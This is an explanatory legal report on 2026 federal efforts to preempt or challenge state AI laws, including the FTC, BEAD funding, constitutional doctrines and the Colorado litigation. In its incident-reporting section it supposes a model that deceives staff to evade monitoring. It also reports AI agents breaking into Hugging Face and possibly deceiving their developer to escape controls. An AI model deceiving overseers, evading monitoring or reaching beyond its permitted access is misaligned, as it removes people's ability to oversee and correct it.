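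Connecticut's 2026 act could be vulnerable to the same argument. According to Arnold & Porter, employers there cannot cite their use of an automated tool as a defense to a discrimination claim, and courts may treat employers more leniently if they tested the tool for bias. Texas requires proof that a company intended to discriminate, so the Justice Department's objection to liability for unintentional disparities would not apply there. Neither the December 2025 order nor the FTC's announcement names Connecticut or Texas.

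The FTC's statement was still a proposal in the latest reports, and the public could comment on it until 31 July 2026. In a final version, the agency would explain how it interprets federal law, but SB 26-189 would remain enforceable unless a court blocked it.

### Did the Commerce Department publish its list?

The clearest guide to the administration's targets would be the list of "onerous" state laws that the Commerce Department had to publish by 11 March 2026, but no copy of the department's evaluation has been found. A 19 April article in The Next Web appears to be wrong in reporting that the department met the deadline and flagged laws in Colorado, California and New York. The article does not cite or quote the evaluation.

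Five days after that article, Axios reported that the evaluation was overdue and that Commerce's spokespeople had not responded to its request for comment. In June, the Washington Legal Foundation's commentary still described the list as missing. Roll Call reported that the broadband notice, which depends on the list, had not appeared by late September. This suggests but does not prove that the list was still unpublished in the fall.

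The Next Web may have mistaken a prediction for the finished list. A 6 March client alert from the law firm Butzel, *Department of Commerce Report on State Artificial Intelligence Laws* (2026), described what the evaluation was expected to contain and named the same three states as drawing federal attention.

The list would matter most for broadband funding. The Markup put California's potential broadband funding at $1.8 billion, although the state had already committed much of it to specific projects. Listing a California law would threaten only the state's non-deployment funds. The Justice Department does not need the list to go to court, and it acted against the Colorado and Minnesota laws without it.

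### Laws that commentators expect the government to target

Without an official list of targeted laws, commentators have relied on the order's criteria, which cover laws that require altered AI outputs or compel disclosures. ZwillGen's *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025) predicted that the likely targets would be rules requiring bias testing, impact assessments and transparency. Baker Botts (2026) named California's SB 53 and AB 2013 and New York's RAISE Act, along with the growing number of state laws on deepfakes, chatbot disclosures and automated employment decisions.

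SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold intended to catch only the largest models. They must publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Developers that, together with their affiliates, have annual revenue over $500 million must also publish a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from these larger developers. SB 53 also protects employees who report serious dangers.

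New York's RAISE Act largely follows California's approach. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state has already opened registration for large frontier developers, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

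Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026, after most of these predictions were made, so its exposure is inferred from its resemblance to the California and New York laws. It also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits, starting in 2028. An audit requirement is more intrusive than a duty to publish a document, because the company must let outsiders check whether it keeps its promises.

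There is little direct evidence of federal hostility to these frontier laws. The leaked draft of the December 2025 order attacked California's SB 53 before the White House removed the reference. In February 2026, The Next Web reported, the White House wrote to a leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to House Bill 286 and considered it unfixable. The bill would have required frontier developers to publish safety and child protection plans, and would have protected whistleblowers. It used the same computing threshold as SB 53 and capped penalties at $1 million, so the White House presumably dislikes California's law too. But it opposed the Utah bill through political pressure, and a lawsuit against an enacted law would need a legal argument.

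Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers that offer generative AI to Californians to post a summary of their training data online. The summary must cover where the data came from and whether it includes copyrighted material or personal information. The act has no penalty of its own, so the state would probably have to enforce it through its general law against unfair business practices. Developers may object that the act makes them reveal trade secrets or speak against their will, which is the kind of disclosure problem the order describes.

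The Markup also listed two California laws that are less convincing as likely targets. One stops companies from blaming an AI system for harm when they defend themselves in court, and the other prohibits using algorithms to raise prices. Neither law makes a model give false answers or requires a company to disclose anything, so the government would need another legal argument, such as that the laws burden interstate commerce.

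It is harder to judge whether laws on companion chatbots are exposed. Morrison Foerster (2025) considered it unclear whether the Commerce Department would include California's SB 243 or New York's AI companion law on its list. The order's child safety exemption does not apply to the list or to lawsuits, and a chatbot law may protect adults as well as children.

### Reporting a serious incident in California and New York

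The California and New York reporting rules are an example of what these laws require. Suppose a developer with $600 million in annual revenue has trained a model above the computing threshold. At 9 a.m. on Monday, 1 March 2027, the developer confirms that the model deceived its staff to get around their monitoring. The deception happened outside any test designed to provoke such behavior, and it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The developer must report it as a critical safety incident in both states.

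| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | Oversight office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Time allowed | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deadline in this example | Tuesday, 16 March | 9 a.m. on Thursday, 4 March |
| Maximum penalty for a first violation | $1 million | $1 million |

In its report to California, the company must give the date of the incident, explain why the incident qualifies, describe it briefly in plain language, and say whether it involved the company's internal use of the model. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the company cannot wait 15 days and must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

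The company would probably write its report for New York first and send California a similar one, perhaps with more detail, so reporting to the second state would add little work for this incident. The administration's complaint about a patchwork of state rules would be stronger if many more states set their own definitions and deadlines. SB 53 partly prepares California for a national rule by allowing the state's emergency office to accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting standard instead. If the same incident had happened in 2026, the company would have had to report it only in California, because New York's law was not yet in force.

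Many alarming incidents may not have to be reported. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, when California's SB 53 was already in force. But the law counts a loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody is known to have been hurt. The break-in could still qualify if the agents deceived OpenAI to escape its controls, did so outside a test designed to elicit deception, and thereby showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

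## Could the federal government win, and what do the states argue in reply?

The federal government could defeat parts of some state AI laws, but none of its legal theories would defeat most of those laws. Its best chance is under the First Amendment, against laws that make a company express opinions or that restrict what a model may produce. The dormant Commerce Clause, the first ground for lawsuits in the December 2025 order, has been a weaker argument since 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California law on pork. The FTC cannot override state law with a policy statement, and the president probably cannot add an AI condition to broadband grants without permission from Congress.

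Few judges have had to apply these doctrines to AI, so predicting how they will do it is partly guesswork. The Justice Department has itself brought only one constitutional claim, an equal protection challenge to Colorado's 2024 act, and the court never decided it. Much of the argument for the federal side therefore comes from the order, the FTC, companies' lawsuits and sympathetic lawyers.

### The dormant Commerce Clause after the pork case

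Courts infer the dormant Commerce Clause from Congress's power over interstate commerce. Arnold & Porter's *Restrictions under the Dormant Commerce Clause on State Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) presents the doctrine as a possible limit on state AI laws. The firm wrote the memorandum for an industry group nine days before Trump signed the order.

A state law that discriminates against out-of-state businesses is almost always invalid. In 1935, for example, the Supreme Court ruled against a New York law that barred dealers from selling out-of-state milk they had bought for less than New York's minimum price. The law protected New York's farmers from cheaper competitors.

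A law that treats everyone alike gets a more forgiving test, named after *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). The law survives unless its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" in relation to its local benefits. In *Pike*, Arizona ordered a company to pack its Arizona cantaloupes in the state instead of at its existing plant in California, so that the boxes would carry Arizona's name. The company would have had to spend about $200,000 on a new plant, and the Court did not think that improving the reputation of Arizona's melons could justify the expense.

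The Supreme Court's *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) made such challenges harder. California had banned the sale of certain pork from the offspring of sows kept in stalls too small to turn around in. Californians eat about 13 percent of the country's pork, and nearly all of it comes from other states, so farmers there would have to change their barns. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Narrows Dormant Commerce Clause and Upholds State Animal Welfare Law*, the producers conceded that the law burdened farmers inside and outside California equally. All nine justices rejected the producers' argument that a state law is almost always invalid if in practice it controls commerce in other states.

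The justices split over *Pike*. Five thought the producers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden on interstate commerce, which would normally have let the case proceed. But one of the five, Amy Coney Barrett, voted against the producers because she, like Neil Gorsuch and Clarence Thomas, did not think judges could weigh higher costs against Californians' moral objection to cruelty. The other six justices accepted that courts can still do this kind of balancing, so the *Pike* test survived and gives the administration some basis for an argument.

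People who favor federal control say that argument is stronger for AI than for pork. R Street Institute's *Congress Should Lead on AI Policy, Not the States* contends that developing and deploying AI involves interstate commerce and speech much more than older technologies did. A developer usually trains one model for the whole country, whereas a farmer can keep a separate barn for the California market. A post on Notice & Comment, an administrative law blog, adds that judges have reason to step in because a state may advance its own interests at other states' expense, and Congress has little capacity to notice and correct it.

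The venture capital firm a16z, which invests in AI companies, says in *The Dormant Commerce Clause Explained* that Congress should govern the national AI market and states should police harmful uses within their borders. That division is reasonable, but it is a policy proposal. The Supreme Court has never ruled that states lose their power over a product, such as pork or AI, because its market is national.

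The states can answer a claim of discrimination by arguing that their laws treat in-state and out-of-state businesses alike. Vanderbilt Law School's *HAL 9000 Among the Several States* finds this true of every significant state AI law it considers, so a challenger would have to prove an undue burden instead.

#### Testing California's SB 53

Suppose a large developer based in Texas sells a chatbot to Californians and asks a federal court to strike down SB 53, California's law on safety disclosures by frontier developers.

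The judge would first ask whether the law discriminates against out-of-state companies. SB 53 applies the same computing and revenue thresholds to every company, wherever it is based. Several of the largest developers it covers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, have their headquarters in California. The state is therefore regulating its own companies at least as heavily as those from other states, and the Texas company would almost certainly lose on this point.

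The company might then object that California is regulating training that takes place in Texas. *Ross* is a serious obstacle to that objection, because the pork law also changed what businesses did in other states. But the Court left some room for challenges to laws that directly regulate transactions with no connection to the state, such as an Illinois law on corporate takeovers that it struck down in 1982. A developer with no customers, staff or offices in California could use that precedent more easily than a company that sells its chatbot there.

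Under the remaining test, *Pike*, the burden of SB 53 looks lighter than that of making farmers rebuild barns, because the law makes the company publish and report on its safety work but does not tell it how to train a model.

The company would probably argue that the burden comes from the states' laws combined. A 1959 Supreme Court case supports this kind of argument. The Court struck down an Illinois rule that required curved mudguards on trucks because Arkansas required straight ones, so no truck could legally cross both states with the same equipment. But California's and New York's rules do not conflict in this way, since a developer can obey both. The argument would be stronger if one state required something that another prohibited.

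California would argue that SB 53 benefits its residents by giving earlier warning of catastrophic risks. The company could reply that the risks are speculative and that any catastrophe would be national. SB 53 would probably survive, because a judge who shared Barrett's view would not weigh safety against compliance costs at all, and a judge who did would need evidence that the costs were clearly excessive. The December 2025 order contains no estimate of those costs.

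#### Laws that reach into a product

A state law that dictated how a model behaves for everyone would be easier to challenge, because a developer might have to change the product nationwide. The challenge would depend heavily on whether the developer could limit the change to one state. *The Relevance of Ross to Geolocation and the Dormant Commerce Clause*, an online essay in the Texas Law Review, argues that the validity of state internet laws should depend partly on whether services can reliably tell which state a user is in.

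By that standard, Minnesota's nudify ban and Colorado's replacement act look fairly safe. An image service could switch off a feature for users in Minnesota, at some cost and with some errors, and a bank knows which of its borrowers live in Colorado. California's and New York's frontier laws are harder to confine to one state, since a company trains a model before it knows who will use it. But these laws mostly require documents, and a company can publish the same documents for everyone.

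### The First Amendment and compulsory disclosure

The First Amendment limits a government's power to compel speech as well as its power to restrict it. AI transparency laws require companies to publish information, so they raise a First Amendment question. According to Lawfare, the result can depend on how strict a test the court applies.

The lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court let the state require him to disclose this. Under *Zauderer*, a state can generally make a business give customers "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about its services if the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate interest and not unduly burdensome.

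Outside that category, courts usually apply strict scrutiny to laws that compel particular speech. The state must show that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it, and few laws pass. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to apply the lenient test to a California rule that made some pregnancy clinics post notices about state-funded services, including abortion.

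#### Summaries of training data

Courts are already considering how these tests apply to AB 2013, California's law on training data. xAI sued the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, in late 2025. It brought claims under the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments, according to *xAI v. Bonta* from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law during the case because xAI had not shown it was likely to win, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026).

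California has a good argument for the lenient test. Where a dataset came from and whether it includes copyrighted work are facts that tell customers something about the product. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, describes the law as modest on its face, and noted in January that the state had not yet enforced it. xAI could reply that the law forces it to disclose information its customers have not asked for, in order to help copyright owners and critics. *Zauderer* concerned an advertisement that was misleading without the disclosure, and judges disagree about how far the case extends beyond that.

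In its Fifth Amendment claim, xAI says its datasets are trade secrets and that California is taking their value by requiring the company to describe them. The Supreme Court recognized in 1984 that trade secrets can be property, but also held that a company has a weak claim if it handed over information knowing that the government might disclose it. California enacted AB 2013 in 2024, more than a year before it took effect, so the claim should be weaker for data xAI collected after enactment. A high-level summary might also reveal very little that a competitor could use. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, published by an advocacy group that supports the law, points out that some of the material xAI wants to protect belongs to other people, and that Anthropic and OpenAI are working to comply.

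xAI appealed to the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and eight other western states. The free speech group behind the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) filed a brief in July arguing that transparency laws help the public make informed choices about AI. CAIDP expected a decision later in 2026. A ruling for xAI would help the administration more than any of its own filings has so far, because it would give other developers a precedent against compulsory disclosure.

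#### Safety frameworks

SB 53's safety frameworks are more vulnerable to a legal challenge than AB 2013's summaries because they require judgment. A developer must explain how it assesses catastrophic risk, and two companies may honestly reach different conclusions about the same model. The Ninth Circuit has been suspicious of laws that compel this kind of assessment. In 2024 it ruled that X was likely to win its challenge to a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech, extremism and disinformation. A month earlier it had ruled against a requirement that online businesses assess and report the risk of children seeing harmful content on their services.

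A challenger could say that SB 53 similarly forces companies to give opinions on a contested subject. California would answer that the earlier laws were about speech, because they pressed companies to take positions on what people should be allowed to post. SB 53 covers dangers such as a model helping someone build a weapon, and lets each company describe its precautions in its own words. The state could also compare the frameworks to the risk statements that public companies give investors.

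It is hard to say who would win, and the outcome might differ between parts of the law. A report to a state office that an incident occurred on a certain date is closer to a plain fact than a published theory of catastrophic risk is. A court could strike down the framework requirement but keep incident reporting and whistleblower protections.

#### Limits on what a model may produce

Laws that forbid certain outputs are the most vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge, except those that target unprotected material. In 2024 a federal judge blocked most of a California law against deceptive election deepfakes, finding that it restricted too much protected speech, including satire. Minnesota's nudify ban serves a stronger interest, since it protects identifiable people from sexual humiliation, but its broad wording could also restrict too much protected speech.

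The free-speech argument is weaker for the administration's complaint about Colorado. A model's written answers may be expressive, though some justices have treated that as an open question. But a score that leads a bank to reject a mortgage application is part of a business decision. States have long prohibited discrimination in lending and hiring, even though those decisions involve words and numbers.

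### The FTC's claim that federal law already preempts state laws

The December 2025 order also tries to use an existing federal law against the states: Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans deceptive business practices. The order called for a policy statement, and the FTC voted 2-0 to publish a draft, *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which appeared in the Federal Register on 7 July. Colorado was at the center of the proposal, according to *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026).

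Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) sets out the FTC's reasoning. AI companies have told customers, "explicitly and implicitly," that their systems aim to serve the user's goals accurately. A company that quietly steers a system toward another goal may be deceiving its customers, and wanting to comply with state law is no defense. The FTC concludes that a state law requiring such deception conflicts with Section 5. Hallucinations (false answers that result from the technology's limits) do not by themselves count as deception. A company can avoid liability by disclosing its aims, if the disclosure is prominent and persistent enough to change what customers expect.

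#### Does the FTC have the power?

On 31 July the Massachusetts Attorney General (2026) filed a comment with the FTC on behalf of 21 attorneys general, arguing that only Congress or the courts can declare a state law preempted. They relied on *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986), in which the Supreme Court stopped the FCC from imposing its accounting rules on states setting local telephone rates. The Court said that an agency "literally has no power to act," let alone preempt state law, until Congress gives it that power. The decision could also undermine the FCC disclosure standard proposed in the December 2025 order.

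The FTC concedes that its statute does not expressly preempt state law. It relies on implied preemption, which is a real doctrine, but judges decide whether it applies, and the FTC can use a policy statement to give them its view. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court gave little weight to a federal agency's view that its drug labeling rules preempted state law, partly because the agency had not given states a chance to comment before announcing it. The FTC did ask for comments, so it has avoided that mistake.

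Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), three digital rights groups, found a closer precedent in the FCC's attempt to enforce its 2005 policy statement on internet freedom against Comcast for interfering with file sharing. A federal appeals court threw out the FCC's order in 2010 because policy statements are "not delegations of regulatory authority." The groups also note that the December 2025 order has a separate section requesting a preemption statute from Congress, which would make little sense if the FTC could preempt state laws on its own.

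The FTC could try to write a binding rule instead. Sayyed (2026) says in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* that only formal rulemaking could produce the binding effect the agency wants. The digital rights groups doubt that even a rule would work. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear permission from Congress to make decisions of great economic and political importance, and Section 5 is a short, general ban on unfair and deceptive practices that does not mention AI.

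#### Is there a conflict?

Sayyed's comment is particularly damaging to the FTC because he supports part of its proposal. He once headed the agency's policy planning office and wrote for TechFreedom, the think tank where Jung argued for a federal approach to AI. He agrees that a company can deceive people by hiding what its system is designed to do. But he argues that the deception is the mismatch between what the company says and what it does, which the company can correct by telling the truth.

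Suppose a developer sells Colorado landlords a tool that predicts which applicants will pay their rent, and adjusts the tool's scores to help the landlords comply with the state's anti-discrimination law. Advertising the tool as a pure prediction of payment may deceive the landlords, but the developer can obey both the state law and Section 5 by clearly telling them about the adjustment, so the two laws do not directly conflict.

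The FTC's best answer, as Arnold & Porter describe it, is that a state law can also be invalid if it obstructs a federal law's purpose, even if companies can obey both. The FTC might argue that Colorado's liability rules push developers to alter outputs in ways that are hard to explain fully to customers, which makes hidden distortion more common. Sayyed replies that a disclosure being hard to make is not enough to create this kind of conflict. The FTC would also need evidence that Colorado's law has this effect, and the law is not yet in force.

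Colorado's new act is also an awkward example because, as the three digital rights groups point out, it requires notices and documentation. Requiring companies to give people more information about a tool does not obviously make them lie about it.

#### What counts as accurate?

The attorneys general also reject the FTC's premise that a model has a neutral output that state law distorts. Companies choose a model's training data, adjust its behavior and block dangerous answers before anyone uses it. As an example of biased data that a company might correct for, the attorneys general cite a genetic test that is less accurate for patients who are not white because its data came mostly from white people.

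Their comment cites settlements that the federal government itself has reached. A federal agency settled with a company whose hiring software automatically rejected older applicants, and in February 2026 the Justice Department settled with another whose AI-generated job advertisements excluded US workers. Federal law therefore already requires companies to change some AI outputs. If any legal pressure to change outputs amounted to compelled deception, federal civil rights laws would have the same defect as Colorado's law.

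The FTC's argument is stronger for the adjustments that do reduce accuracy to make results more equal, since a customer who wants the most accurate forecast may care about the loss. The attorneys general go too far when they say that no change companies make to comply with the law reduces accuracy. But a loss of accuracy is a reason to require disclosure, and it does not show that a state cannot require the adjustment.

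The proposal has its own First Amendment problem. Sayyed observes that all its examples of hidden aims, such as "equity" or correcting historical injustices, are from one side of politics, and that it exempts safety refusals and cybersecurity limits without explaining why customers would expect those. The digital rights groups compare it to a federal agency deciding which newspapers are accurate and making the others carry a disclaimer. An administration that objects to California's compulsory disclosures would have difficulty defending the proposal in court.

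Even groups that worry about state AI laws had reservations about the FTC's proposed policy statement on AI accuracy. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, agreed that the laws raise free speech problems but urged the FTC to be cautious about its own powers. R Street Institute's *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026) recommended focusing on the burdens states put on interstate commerce and leaving AI speech alone. EPIC (2026) opposed the proposal.

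The Federal Register still listed the document as a proposal at the end of August 2026, and no final version has been found since. A final version would let the FTC warn companies that following a state law will not protect them from a federal case. Some companies might change their products to avoid an investigation.

### Can the government withhold broadband money?

The BEAD threat raises a different question, because the federal government can often use conditions on funding to get states to do what it cannot order them to do. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court allowed Congress to withhold 5 percent of federal highway money from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol, even though it assumed that Congress might not have the power to set a national drinking age directly.

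*Dole* also set limits. Spending must serve the general welfare, and Congress must state its conditions clearly, so that states know what they are agreeing to. The conditions should relate to the purpose of the program, and they must not require a state to violate the Constitution. The pressure on states must not amount to compulsion. The Court enforced this last limit in *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), when it ruled that Congress could not force states to expand Medicaid by threatening to take away all their existing Medicaid money.

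The amounts suggest that compulsion would be a hard argument for states to win over BEAD.

| Dispute | Money at stake | Rough share of a state's budget | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Dole* (1987) | 5 percent of certain highway funds | Less than 0.5 percent in South Dakota | Court allowed the condition |
| *NFIB* (2012) | All federal Medicaid money | More than 10 percent on average | Court found the threat coercive |
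| BEAD condition, using Colorado's case | $405.9 million, by Cooley's estimate | About 1 percent of one year's budget | No ruling |

Colorado would lose $405.9 million once, whereas states receive Medicaid money every year. The state would not want to lose that money, but it could afford to refuse.

The states' much better argument is that Congress did not set the condition. *Dole* and *NFIB* both concerned conditions that Congress had written into law. Congress created BEAD in 2021 to extend internet service and said nothing in the statute about state AI laws. The president has no spending power of his own. In 2018 the Ninth Circuit ruled that Trump could not withhold grants from cities that limited their cooperation with immigration officers, because Congress had not authorized the condition. A federal judge in Rhode Island ruled similarly in 2025 on immigration conditions attached to disaster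 grants.

The administration could argue that the BEAD statute itself permits a condition on AI. The statute lets the head of the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that runs the program, approve additional uses of leftover money that advance the program's goals. But the power to approve more uses for the money is an uncertain basis for excluding a state because of an unrelated law.

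The order tries to link state AI laws to broadband funding by directing the Commerce Department to explain how fragmented state AI rules threaten networks built with BEAD money and the growth of AI applications that depend on fast connections. The link is easiest to make for a state law that discourages people from using AI online. It is very weak for SB 53, since a rural household's internet service does not depend on whether OpenAI publishes a safety framework. The Supreme Court has never struck down a funding condition only because it was unrelated to the program, so states would be unwise to rely on a lack of connection alone.

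The federal government's case is also weak on notice, because states had agreed to take part in BEAD and submitted their final spending plans before Trump signed the order. In *NFIB*, the Court warned against surprising states with new conditions after they have accepted a program. The government could reply that states had no settled right to the leftover money, because NTIA had not yet decided how they could use it.

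NTIA may also have made a procedural mistake. Cooley's *GAO Opinion Complicates NTIA's BEAD 'Benefit of the Bargain' Rule* (2025) explains that the agency had not sent Congress its 2025 changes favoring cheaper projects, although the Congressional Review Act requires agencies to submit new rules. *New BEAD*, a post on the industry blog POTs and PANs, reports that most states had specific plans for their leftover funds, but perhaps not for the larger sums the changes produced. A notice that excluded states over their AI laws could face the same procedural objection if it counted as a rule.

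No state is known to have lost BEAD money because of an AI law. In early March 2026 the head of NTIA postponed the guidance to review comments and consult state broadband officials, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026). NTIA still had not issued the notice in late September. By then it had approved every state's and territory's final plan for building networks, but Stateside's *Broadband Funding Advances, Digital Equity Returns* described the use of the leftover money as an open question.

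The delay hurts states because they can't spend money that NTIA has not released. Telecompetitor reported that about 160 state legislators from both parties had asked the Commerce Department to release the money. No lawsuit over the AI condition has come to light. A court would probably consider a challenge premature until the department names the states it wants to exclude or refuses to pay a state.

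## How did state attorneys general respond, in court and outside it?

The attorneys general of Colorado and Minnesota, whose AI laws the Justice Department has opposed in court, took nearly opposite approaches. Phil Weiser of Colorado agreed not to enforce his state's act while legislators worked on replacing it, and he now has a court order against him. Keith Ellison of Minnesota defended his state's nudify ban and defeated xAI's first two requests to suspend it, but on 2 October 2026 an appeals court halted enforcement while it considers the case.

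xAI started both lawsuits. No case has come to light in which the federal government itself sued a state over an AI law. Outside these two cases, attorneys general have objected to preemption in letters and comments, and have kept investigating AI companies under laws they already had.

### xAI and the Justice Department against Colorado

xAI sued Weiser in federal court in Denver on 9 April 2026, less than three months before Colorado's 2024 act on algorithmic discrimination was due to take effect. xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) begins by presenting AI systems as "instruments of enlightenment and free expression." The company argued that the act compelled speech, favored some viewpoints over others and burdened users' speech, according to Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026), in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, an alert from the law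 firm Jenner & Block. xAI also argued that the act regulated companies outside Colorado, was too vague and violated equal protection.

The Justice Department moved to intervene in the case on 24 April. Judge Daniel Domenico granted the motion the same day, and the United States became a plaintiff with its own complaint, according to the court docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*. AI Law Wiki's *DOJ Joins xAI Colorado AI Law Challenge 2026* wrongly describes the filing as a statement of interest, which would have left the government outside the case.

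Domenico's order also helps explain why the federal complaint is so narrow. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 gives the United States an unconditional right to join an equal protection case if the attorney general certifies that the case is of general public importance. The acting attorney general had done so, so the judge had to let the government join. The statute gives the government no similar right in cases about free speech or interstate commerce. The December 2025 order lists interstate commerce as its first ground for lawsuits, but only xAI raised that claim. As Cooper and colleagues point out, the federal complaint does not mention the state AI law's effects on other states.

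#### The equal protection argument

Under the Fourteenth Amendment, courts apply strict scrutiny when a state makes decisions depend on race, and such rules rarely survive. Colorado's act did not order companies to prefer anyone, so the department had to argue that the act led to racial preferences indirectly. It reasoned that a model's results will nearly always differ somewhat between groups, so a company that faces penalties for such differences will track its results by race and sex and adjust the model until the gaps shrink. In the department's words, "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance." The department's argument holds the state responsible for these adjustments because companies make them under threat of penalties.

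Suppose a lender's model approves 60 percent of applicants from one group and 50 percent from another. The lender could close the gap by accepting lower scores from the second group. Some applicants would then get loans only because of their group, which is the outcome the department objects to. But the lender might instead find that the model relies heavily on applicants' zip codes, which are poor predictors of repayment. Dropping zip codes for everyone could narrow the gap without treating any applicant according to race.

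Colorado's act required reasonable care, not equal results, so the lender could have argued that the second remedy was enough. The department's argument is more convincing when no neutral fix is available, because a company worried about a lawsuit might then adjust scores by group.

The Supreme Court has not settled this question. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), it ruled against the city of New Haven for throwing out a firefighters' promotion exam after white candidates did much better than Black candidates. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote separately that the Court would eventually have to decide whether laws against disparate impact violate equal protection. In 2015 the Court allowed disparate impact claims under federal housing law, with limits meant to keep defendants from adopting quotas. Federal employment law also prohibits some unintentional disparities, so a ruling that accepted the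 department's whole argument would threaten federal statutes as well as Colorado's.

The department's other target was the act's exemption for increasing diversity or redressing past discrimination. The wording that Cooper and colleagues quote covered only systems whose sole purpose was "expanding an applicant, customer, or participant pool" for those reasons. That would include a tool that advertised a job to more women, but probably not one that chose a woman over a better-qualified man. Other anti-discrimination laws would still have applied to exempted systems.

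Clark (2026), in *Trump Administration's Challenge to CO's AI Law & More*, called the case consistent with the administration's other challenges to diversity programs since January 2025. In the Justice Department's announcement, Harmeet Dhillon, head of its Civil Rights Division, accused Colorado of making companies "infect their products with woke DEI ideology." The announcement did not mention the AI Litigation Task Force, but Cooper and colleagues thought the intervention could still have come from Trump's order. Even so, the intervention is weak evidence that the department would challenge a law with no anti-bias rules.

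#### Weiser's response

Weiser showed little resistance. Mekelburg reports in *DOJ Joins Musk's xAI Suit Against Colorado AI Discrimination Law* that his office declined to comment on the day the department intervened. He did not oppose the intervention and joined xAI and the department in asking the court to suspend the case. In their joint motion, they noted that legislators might replace or amend the act before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction*.

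Colorado's attorney general is usually quick to fight this administration. *Defending Colorado*, his office's list of its federal cases, counts 80 lawsuits against the administration that he filed or joined between January 2025 and 8 September 2026. It records 45 as successful so far and eight as unsuccessful.

His restraint in the AI case probably had more to do with the act than with Washington. He could not have kept the government out, because it had a statutory right to join. He also had doubts about the act. Cooper and colleagues report that he and Governor Jared Polis had warned that a "state-by-state patchwork of regulation" would make it harder to build a strong technology sector. The White House makes a very similar complaint.

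On 27 April Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung granted the joint request in *Minute Order* (Chung, 2026), which barred Weiser from starting any enforcement action or investigation over violations of the 2024 act, or of any replacement that legislators passed in the same session. The bar lasts until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, an order that would stop enforcement while the case continues. xAI has until 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules to make that request.

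The order therefore also covers SB 26-189, the replacement act that Polis signed on 14 May. It is less clear which companies the order protects. Cooper and colleagues describe an agreement not to enforce the act against xAI, but Chung did not limit the order to xAI.

If the order protects every company, Colorado could lose several months of enforcement. The replacement act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Suppose the state adopts its rules on 1 March, xAI files its request on the last permitted day, 29 March, and the judge refuses it on 30 June. The attorney general could then pursue only violations after 14 July. The state could never penalize a bank that failed in February to tell a rejected mortgage applicant about the right to a human review, because the order protects companies based on when the violation happened. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, so nobody else could bring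 the case.

By 16 November 2026, xAI had not asked for the injunction. The only docket entries since April concerned a lawyer's withdrawal. The federal complaint still challenges the 2024 act, including a duty Colorado has since removed, so the department would have to rewrite much of its argument to challenge the new law.

### Did the threat cause Colorado's rewrite?

Polis signed the replacement act five weeks after xAI sued and 20 days after the Justice Department joined the case. Colorado had been trying to change the original act since long before the lawsuit, so the timing does not show that Washington forced the state to give way.

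Critics from across the political spectrum had attacked the act since it passed in May 2024, and legislators had repeatedly failed to agree on amendments. In August 2025 they postponed its start from February to June 2026. That was more than three months before Trump signed the December 2025 order and eight months before any lawsuit. When xAI sued, legislators were already trying to amend the act and delay it again, according to the law firm Proskauer. The firm thought the lawsuit reflected growing concern that legislators would not finish in time.

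The changes themselves do not clearly show the lawsuit's influence either. Legislators removed the separate duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, the department's main target, but they also exempted many routine business uses, which has nothing to do with equal protection.

Legislators had their own reason to act in May, because their regular session was ending and the old act was due to take effect on 30 June. The court order had also eased some of the pressure from the lawsuit by stopping Weiser from enforcing the act. If legislators had only wanted to avoid a fight with Washington, they could have left the act alone for a while or postponed it again.

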